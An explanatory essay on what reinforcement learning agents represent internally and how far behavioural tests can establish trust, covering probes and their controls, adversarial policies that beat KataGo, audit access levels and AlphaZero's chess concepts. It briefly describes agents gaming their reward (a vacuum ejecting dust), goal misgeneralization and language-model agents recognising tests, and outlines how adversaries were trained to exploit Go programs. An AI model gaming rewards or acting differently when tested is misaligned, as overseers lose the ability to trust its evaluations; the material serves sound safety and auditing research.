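# What reinforcement learning agents know inside, and what that means for trusting them

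## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means for a network to know something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go, control robots and steer cars, and chatbot developers use it in the late stages of training. The program that learns is called an agent. It observes a situation, chooses an action and then faces the situation that results. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, a very large set of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such an agent would want to know what it has learned, whether it acts on that knowledge and what it is pursuing. Interpretability researchers look for the answers inside the network.

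### How an agent learns

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

A simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. Its observation is the square it is standing on, its actions are moves in four directions, and its reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other step. At first the mouse wanders at random. When it finds the cheese, the training algorithm makes the moves that led there a little more likely, and after many runs the mouse goes more or less straight to the cheese. It must still try an unpromising move now and then, or it would never find a better route.

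Most algorithms count a late reward for less than an early one. They multiply it by a discount factor, written γ, once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that when γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The shorter route is therefore worth slightly more.

Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much discounted reward will follow from a situation. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by means of the next one:

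V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received on the way, and η is a small step size. Suppose the mouse's current square has an estimated value of 0.50, and it moves, without reward, to a square valued at 0.80. The target is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, rising to about 0.53. Over many runs, these corrections spread the value of the cheese back through the maze until each square's estimated value reflects its distance from the cheese.

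The mouse is a model-free agent, which learns what to do without learning to predict what each move will lead to. A model-based agent has an explicit model of its environment, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a component that mimics the environment's behaviour. The agent can use the model to search, simulating several courses of action before it takes any of them, as a chess program does when it works through possible replies. A search can leave a record of the moves it covered and their scores, which a person can read even if the network that produced the scores remains opaque. A model-free agent leaves no such record. If it plans at all, the planning happens in the numbers inside its network, and researchers have to demonstrate that it is there.

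### Weights and activations

In a small maze, the mouse's value function and policy can be stored in a table that anyone can read, with one row per square. There are far too many possible camera images or chess positions to list in a table, so agents that handle them use a neural network instead.

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers its layer receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each possible action. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network computes new activations for every observation.

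An engineer can print every weight in a network. Together with the layout of the layers, the weights determine how the network will respond to any input, but reading them reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces this difficulty to the fact that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The weights have no labels, and two fully connected layers of a thousand neurons each have a million weights between them. The effect of any one weight also depends on many others.

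Neurons are not reliable units of meaning either. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, partly because networks store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. A concept can also be spread over many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from neuroscience, where researchers could still read task variables from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. Having a network's weights is roughly like having a compiled program without its source code, except that the network never had source code.

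### Four meanings of "the network knows"

A person who knows that a bridge is closed will usually say so when asked, and will take another road. In a network these things come apart. "The network knows X" can mean any of the following:

- X is decodable: a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations, can predict X from them.
- X is used: the agent's actions depend on the activations that carry X, and would change in a fitting way if those activations changed.
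- X is stored: the weights hold X, so that the network can supply it when the current observation does not contain it.
- X is stated: the agent can put X into words.

The gap between decodable and used bears most directly on trust, and an invented robot shows how it can arise. The robot carries boxes through a warehouse and has to choose between a left and a right aisle. Suppose that the last layer before the choice has only two activations. One of them, a, is the number of metres by which the left aisle is shorter. The other, b, is 1 when a person is standing in the left aisle and 0 when no one is. The score for turning left is

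(1 × a) + (0 × b)

and the robot turns left whenever the score is above zero. A probe that reads b will detect the person every time, and an engineer who saw that result might conclude that the robot knows when someone is in its way. The robot will drive into the aisle regardless, because the weight on b is zero. Training could easily leave things like this. The person appears in the camera image, the early layers pass much of the image along, and if no reward ever depended on people, nothing pushed that weight away from zero.

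Experiments on language models have found the same gap, though less cleanly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on cases that the model had answered wrongly still picked out the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe but did not change the model's behaviour, while removing features that the probe and model shared flipped the model's output much more often.

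In a related experiment, *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) trained a network only to answer questions about its surroundings in small grid worlds. Its maps of which squares were reachable overlapped almost perfectly with the truth (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its average return was only 0.31 when it had to act. A network trained only to act had an average return of 0.89 and scored 0.72 on the maps. Because the question-answering network was never trained to act, its poor return doesn't prove that it left knowledge unused. The comparison shows that having accurate information about a world is separate from acting competently in it, and that a high score on one is weak evidence about the other.

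*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes the information an internal state carries from the format in which it carries it. For example, the retina's output contains information about an object's identity, but a simple linear readout can extract it only after further processing. A simple probe may therefore fail to decode information that is present, and a very powerful probe may decode information that the rest of the network cannot use.

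A change in behaviour after someone tampers with a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses the information in them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. A person exploits the map's information by navigating with it, but not by soaking up spilled milk with it. Similarly, damaging a network's activations may change its actions for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. If the robot really used b, setting b to 1 should make it avoid the left aisle, not just drive badly.

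Stored knowledge differs from decodable knowledge in how long it lasts. "The king is in check" is true of one position, and a probe tests whether it can be decoded from the activations for that position. "A king and rook can defeat a lone king" is true of chess in general, and if a program stores it anywhere, it does so in the weights, which remain when the program is switched off. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure stored knowledge in language models. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and defines the degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in five of them, the degree of knowledge is 5/6, or 0.83. The score can come from the model's output probabilities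 or from a probe on its activations. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe revealed more knowledge than the outputs did, by a relative average of 40%, with a range from 14% in one model to 57% in another. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Some apparent cases of hidden knowledge can be explained by a bias toward one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined yes-or-no judgments in which models preferred "yes" more strongly for valid cases than for invalid ones, but preferred it so strongly overall that they always answered "yes". Refitting one threshold raised accuracy to 81%, so the information was already in the output scores. Such a bias cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because raising every score by the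 same amount does not change how the answers rank.

Only agents that produce language can make statements about what they know; a chess network outputs moves. Even when an agent can speak, its silence about something is poor evidence that it doesn't know it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained models never to say a particular word, yet simple probes could still identify the word from the activations almost perfectly. The paper calls this a persistent trace and does not treat it as a sign that the models were using the concept. A model may also recite a safety rule that plays no part in how it chooses its actions.

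### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

A classifier takes one input, such as an X-ray image, and returns one label. An agent's choices affect its later choices, and as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) points out, the reward may come only many actions later. The reason for a choice can therefore lie in the future. If a chess program gives up its queen to gain an advantage several moves later, the move looks foolish to an observer who considers only the present position. Counterfactual explanations, which are popular for classifiers, can tell a rejected loan applicant what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that the definition of these explanations has to change for agents, because agents act in sequence and their choices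 reflect goals and plans as well as the current input.

Agents also produce their own training data. In supervised learning, someone supplies the examples and their correct answers, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data shift whenever the policy changes, which can make training unstable. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) says this breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. A mouse that settled early on turning left will have seen little of the right half of the maze, and what its network has learned about that half may be worthless. Because no dataset was assembled in advance, an auditor cannot discover this by inspecting one.

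Explanations also differ in what they explain. An explanation of an action accounts for one decision. For example, the warehouse robot turned left because the left aisle was 12 metres shorter. An explanation of a strategy describes behaviour across many situations, such as the robot always taking the shorter aisle and recharging when its battery runs low. An explanation of a goal identifies the outcome that the behaviour serves, which might be reaching the loading dock or reaching the yellow sign that hung over the dock throughout training. These two goals produce the same actions and the same strategy until someone moves the sign.

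An agent can learn to earn reward in ways its designers never intended, so knowing the reward is not enough to tell us what the agent has learned. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can keep cleaning.

Research has covered these targets unevenly. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from habits carried over from work on classifiers. The survey's three targets do not include goals.

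### Language-model agents and high-stakes uses

A language model is a network that continues text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or tasks completed correctly. It becomes an agent when its output has effects beyond the conversation. The observation is the text so far, including the results of earlier steps, and the action is the next stretch of text, which may be a reply, a web search or a command for a computer to run. Many of these agents write out a chain of thought, their reasoning in words, before they act. Policy, reward, weights and activations mean the same as for the mouse. But a language-model agent might know or pursue far more things than an agent in a maze or a board game could, and for most of them we have no test as exact as the chess rule for whether a king is in check.

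A use is high-stakes when a wrong action can seriously harm people or do damage that is hard to undo, and no one can stop it in time. Gajcin and Dusparic give autonomous driving and the design of medical treatments as examples, and recall an accident in which an Uber self-driving car failed to stop for a pedestrian. Letting an agent change live computer systems or move money without a person's approval is also high-stakes. The stakes depend on where a network is used as well as on the network itself, since a driving policy that endangers no one in a simulator can kill someone when it controls a car on a public road.

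## What tests of behaviour leave open

"Can people trust this agent?" is too broad a question for any one test to settle. An assessor has to break it into narrower questions that evidence can answer. For the warehouse robot, these would be:

- Is it competent? It should deliver boxes to the right place without hitting anything.
- What does it rely on? It may find its way by the layout of the aisles, or by a strip of tape that happened to be on the floor during training.
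- What is it pursuing? It may be heading for the loading dock or for the yellow sign above it. Competent pursuit of the wrong one is an example of goal misgeneralization.
- Where will it fail? An average success rate does not show which situations cause the failures.
- Will it behave in use as it did in tests? The warehouse may change, and some language-model agents can recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

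An agent can do well on a test of behaviour even though it has learned the wrong thing. For example, a robot that has learned to follow a yellow sign performs well until someone moves the sign, so a test that leaves the sign in place won't reveal the problem.

### The case for testing alone

An agent helps or harms people through its behaviour, which tests measure directly. Driving examiners pass or fail learners on how they drive, without any theory of how a learner's brain recognises a red light. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, argues that auditors should at the very least be able to query a system and see its outputs. Such audits work for any agent, whatever is inside it, and they suit AI systems well because an auditor can easily put thousands of questions to a program.

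Methods that look inside an agent can also mislead. A probe might show that the robot detects people in the aisle even though the robot ignores them when it moves. An assessor who trusted that probe would reach a worse conclusion than one who put a dummy in the aisle and watched. Interpretability researchers don't offer their methods as a replacement for testing. *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, the University of Oxford's announcement of a survey by Barez and colleagues, reports their view that understanding how models work does not solve the problems of AI safety on its own.

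### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the robot completes 10,000 test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high. An agent that fails 100 times in a million uses would have a 37% chance of completing the same test without a failure.

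Showing that a failure rate is very small therefore takes a lot of testing. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, an assessor needs three million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, one robot would have to drive nonstop for nearly six years. A simulator can complete the runs much faster, but the bound then applies only to the agent's behaviour in the simulator.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. If the 10,000 runs repeat only 100 different starting arrangements, and the robot always does the same thing in the same arrangement, the assessor has made only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times weaker.

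Even if the runs are independent, the bound holds only if situations come up in the same proportions in use as in the tests. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Suppose the robot moves to a second warehouse, where a forklift blocks an aisle on 1% of trips, and it crashes on half of those trips. It will crash about 5,000 times in a million trips, which is about 17 times the bound. The 10,000 clean runs included no forklifts, so they provided no evidence about how the robot would handle one. More runs in the first warehouse could tighten the bound, but they wouldn't make it more relevant to the second warehouse.

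Someone can also change the proportions deliberately. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 ordinary episodes, a test of 10,000 episodes will miss it about 90% of the time. An opponent who knows how to create that situation can do so in every episode. Researchers have shown this with programs that play the board game Go.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, and one visit is roughly one position examined.

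Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy, an agent that learns to beat one particular opponent, against the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. As it improved, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions of KataGo and then to versions that searched more.

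The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules of computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With that rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

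By the formula above, those 1,000 games put the adversary's win rate below 0.3%, which was a sound estimate for that adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained a new one against the repaired program, it won all 1,048 games against the version without search. It also won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original program, without the rule about passing, it won 97.3%.

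The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An assessor relying on that estimate would therefore have had no warning. More search helps, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions where KataGo failed to find the right move even with a billion visits.

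This adversary loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, which is a lot for a casual attacker. But people can learn the attack by studying the adversary's games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did so and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same attack against several other strong Go programs.

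For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The report describes the deciding game as a steady contest over territory. Shin faced a later version of KataGo, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the best player in the world won at ordinary Go with a head start, while a much weaker player who knew KataGo's weakness could win even after giving it a head start.

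### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved networks, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

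In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained a new or updated adversary against each one. The first defence was KataGo's own retraining, which had continued since the earlier tests. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

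The table shows how the adversaries did. The results for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
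| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence in the table lost a large share of games to an opponent trained to beat it. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table does not show whether KataGo became safer or weaker over time.

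The defences partly worked. Each network in the arms race quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues found that what the networks learned did not carry over well to new versions of the attack, even though people barely notice the differences between versions and find them about equally easy to defend against. One adversary also exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network.

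The transformer was vulnerable too, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never have to judge such rings correctly. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that do not rely on a single opponent.

These 2024 attacks appear to be the latest published. KataGo is still in training, and its developers added a very strong new network in April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says that KataGo has also released transformer networks and that these misread complicated fights less often. It is an open question whether they can withstand a newly trained adversary, and the 2024 result is a reason not to assume so.

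Testing is still useful. Players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses, so its record was a fair guide to ordinary play. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the programs are so strong and an attacker can only make legal moves. How much the result matters for another agent depends largely on whether anyone would gain by making it fail. An agent that approves payments is far more likely to face such people than a robot in a locked warehouse.

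### What an assessor needs access to

Testing also exposed KataGo's weaknesses, but those tests were more searching. What an assessor can find out depends partly on how much access to the agent the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

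In practice, there are levels of access between testing behaviour alone and having full access to the system. A developer can let an assessor read activations through a controlled connection without handing over the weights. An assessor who has the weights can run a private copy, record or change any activation, and train the copy further to see what behaviour emerges. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to refuse that access.

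The five questions call for different kinds of access:

| Question | What outputs can show | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is it competent? | Success rates on a set of tasks | Training history shows whether the agent had practised on the test tasks |
| What does it rely on? | How its choices change when one part of the input changes | Activations show what information is present, and changing them shows whether the agent uses it |
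| What is it pursuing? | Its choices when two possible goals call for different actions | Training history suggests which goals to compare, and activations may help to tell them apart |
| Where will it fail? | Failures that testers or adversaries manage to provoke | Gradients speed up the search for failures, and training history shows which situations were rare |
| Will it behave in use as in tests? | Differences between test results and records of real use | Deployment records show how conditions differ, and activations may show whether the agent recognises a test |

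Outputs can contribute something to every row, so the two auditing papers are compatible. Black-box access can be the minimum an auditor should have and still be too little for a rigorous audit. How much more access an assessor should insist on depends on the stakes and, in some uses, on the law.

The Go research used slightly more than the moves KataGo played. The adversary also needed KataGo's probabilities for each move, and Wang and colleagues examined activations after they had the attack. They compared a position containing a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. A few groups of neurons in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Retraining against the attack had changed the same groups in a similar way. This is a useful lead on the cause. But the researchers knew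 which positions to compare because the adversary had already found them, so the comparison is not evidence that examining the activations would have revealed the weakness first.

Access to a network's internals can also guide the search for failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on networks that continue a chess game from a list of its moves. In one attack, the opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This requires only the network's output probabilities. In another, a probe reads the positions of the pieces from the network's activations, and the opponent picks the legal move that makes the probe's reading most wrong. This attack relies on the network using the same information to choose its moves. If it doesn't, the attack may cause errors in the probe's reading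 without harming the network's play.

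## Testing whether the network holds a given piece of knowledge

An assessor needs a probe to find out whether a network holds a particular piece of knowledge, such as whether the king is in check in a chess game. An attacker who wants to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations needs one too. If the probe succeeds, the knowledge is decodable, but the probe cannot show whether the agent acts on it.

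### How to train a probe

1. Choose a concept with a precise definition, such as "the player to move is in check".
2. Collect thousands of situations and label each one. In chess, a short program can do the labelling.
3. Run the network on every situation and record its activations.
4. Choose a layer and train a linear classifier to predict the label from that layer's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed.
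5. Test the classifier on situations that it did not see in training.
6. Repeat the training and testing for other layers, because a concept may be decodable at one depth and not at another.

A linear classifier gives each class a score, or logit:

logit for class k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations, and w_k is a list of weights for class k, one per activation. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a layer has three activations, (2, 0.5, 1). If the weights for "in check" are (1, −2, 0.5), that class gets a logit of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the weights for "not in check" are (−0.5, 1, 0.5), that class gets 0, so the probe predicts "in check". Most probes also add a constant to each logit. For a concept that is a number, such as an evaluation of the position, researchers fit a linear regression instead.

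The probe is deliberately linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of activations. Each neuron in the network also starts by computing a weighted sum, so a concept that the probe can extract is probably easy for the rest of the network to extract too.

Testing a probe on an agent takes extra care because consecutive moments in an episode are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the probe is tested on nearly the same data it was trained on. *ALER* (2026), a study of an agent with a memory, avoided this by assigning whole episodes to either the training set or the test set.

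### Why accuracy is often the wrong score

Suppose a probe must predict, for each square of the warehouse floor, whether the robot will next enter it from the north, south, east or west, or never enter it. Of 1,000 squares, the correct answer is "never" for 900 and each of the four directions for 25. A probe that always answers "never" is 90% accurate without using any information from the network.

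The F1 score exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lazy probe has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for "never", which gives an F1 of 0.947. Its F1 is 0 for each of the four directions. Macro F1 is the plain average of the five classes' F1 scores, so it is 0.947 / 5, or about 0.19.

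Another probe might find 20 of the 25 squares for each direction and wrongly assign that direction to five "never" squares. Its accuracy would be 96%, only slightly better than the lazy probe's, but its macro F1 would be about 0.84. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used macro F1 for this reason in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where they probed an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

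Researchers can also balance the data so that every class is equally common, but a balanced score can overstate how reliable a probe would be as an alarm for something rare. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time both when a person is in the aisle and when no one is. If a person is there in 100 of 10,000 situations, the probe will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six will be right.

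### Checking that the probe is not doing the work

A program can work out from the board alone whether a king is in check, so a chess network's input already contains the answer. The network cannot add information about the position. It can only put the information into a form that a simple readout can use. A good probe score is therefore evidence about the network only if the score is better than the probe could have achieved without the network's help. Researchers use four controls:

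- Raw input: they train the same kind of probe on the observation itself. If it scores as well, the network need not have computed anything. For language-model agents, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison with the surface text and other visible data.
- Untrained network: they probe a network with the same layout and random weights. Random layers still mix the input into many new combinations, some of which may happen to suit the concept. A score that beats this one must owe something to training.
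- Random labels: they replace the labels with random ones and train again. A high score here means that the probe can succeed by memorising.
- Small probe: they limit the number of weights or penalise large ones, which leaves the probe less room to memorise or to compute the concept itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* why the size of the probe matters. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

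| Probe | Real labels | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the largest would have scored almost as well on a nonsense task, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is no reason to prefer it. Dropout, a popular way to constrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

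Random labels are a demanding control only when inputs recur, so that the probe can memorise their labels. Words recur in the text given to ELMo, but an agent rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice. If each situation gets its own independent random label, a probe of any size will score at chance on unseen situations, so the control mainly guards against mistakes such as test data leaking into training.

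In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) built a better control for an agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and probed the network's activations on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. If a probe still finds the concept, its success probably doesn't depend on what the network has learned about the game. Most of the concepts passed this test. Two patterns near the edge of the board had low selectivity because the probes found them easily even on scrambled boards, perhaps because they can occur in fewer places.

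*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because pure memorisation is the best way to solve a random-tag task, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when an untrained network replaced the trained one, so the control measures the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is still in common use, and Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for probe performance. These objections are a good reason to run several controls rather than rely on selectivity alone.

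### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of probes on a reinforcement learning agent. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network would have to come from playing chess rather than from imitation. The researchers probed the network without the search it normally runs with. The network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations.

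McGrath and colleagues tested 209 concepts. Of these, 93 came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation that separately scores features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote programs for the other 116, which include whether the player is in check and whether a pawn is pinned to the king. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) still takes its labels from Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, because Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023 and no newer readable version exists.

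For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes on every block and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 new ones, all drawn from a set of 100,000 human games. A sparsity penalty pushed most of the probes' weights to zero. For numerical concepts, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the data and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 95% accuracy scores 0.9.

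Plotting the scores by block and training step provides two controls, because block zero is the raw input and step zero is the untrained network. Many concepts scored low on both controls and much higher in the trained network. A random-number control scored zero everywhere because each position had its own independent number.

The preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), describes several patterns:

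| Concept | Where and when probes could predict it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total evaluation | Very poorly early in training; r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 steps onward |
| Opponent threatens mate in one move | Better and better through the whole depth of the network |
| One side's piece count | From the raw input onward, at every stage of training |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Best in an early block of the trained network, then much worse in later ones |
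| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as the bishop | Poorly even at best |

Scores for many concepts began to climb around 32,000 training steps. Within the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. A second training run gave matching results.

Evidence from play fits this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, examined games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. The version at 32,000 training steps had beaten the one at 16,000 in all 100 games. Kramnik thought the earlier version misjudged material in complex positions and the later one had a solid grasp of it. McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict the network's own estimate of who would win. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight from about step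 32,000 onward.

DeepMind has not released the network, so few outsiders can check the original work. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, therefore repeated the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open project that trains similar networks. They tested eight concepts at 12 stages of training and found very similar patterns. The networks came to represent check first and threats to the queens soon after. The two projects measure training progress differently, so the comparison covers the order in which concepts appeared but not their exact timing.

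In the Hex study, concepts that could win the game immediately were easiest to decode in the final layers, while concepts that would matter only later were easiest to decode in the middle layers.

Some of the probes' errors were informative too. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total evaluation, the probe rated the position as better for White than Stockfish did. Black's queen could be captured in all 12. Stockfish handles such exchanges through search, so its evaluation can ignore them. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead by itself. If so, the probe disagreed with Stockfish in these positions only because the network held information that Stockfish's evaluation left out.

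McGrath and colleagues raise doubts about their own method. No value of r² clearly marks the point at which a concept is present, and some labels include opinions. For example, Stockfish's threat score reflects both which threats exist and how much each one matters, so a low probe score may mean only that AlphaZero's network weighs those threats differently.

The sparsity penalty can also lower a probe's score on the raw input. The difference in material is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a linear probe with enough weights could compute it exactly from the raw input. The sparse probes could predict it only after the network had been trained, because the penalty made them ignore much of the board. A low score on the raw input may therefore reflect the penalty as much as the input, which weakens the comparison for concepts that depend on many squares.

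### When the probe reads a correlate

Suppose everyone in the robot's training images wears an orange vest. A probe for "person in the aisle" could succeed by detecting orange. Testing it on new images from the same warehouse would not reveal the mistake, because the people in those images wear vests too. McGrath and colleagues concede the same limitation in their chess work. Testing their probes on unseen positions shows that whatever the probes detect carries over to new games, but not that it is the concept itself.

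An assessor can expose this fault by finding or creating situations where either the concept or its correlate appears without the other. For example, the assessor could photograph a person without a vest, and a vest on an empty chair.

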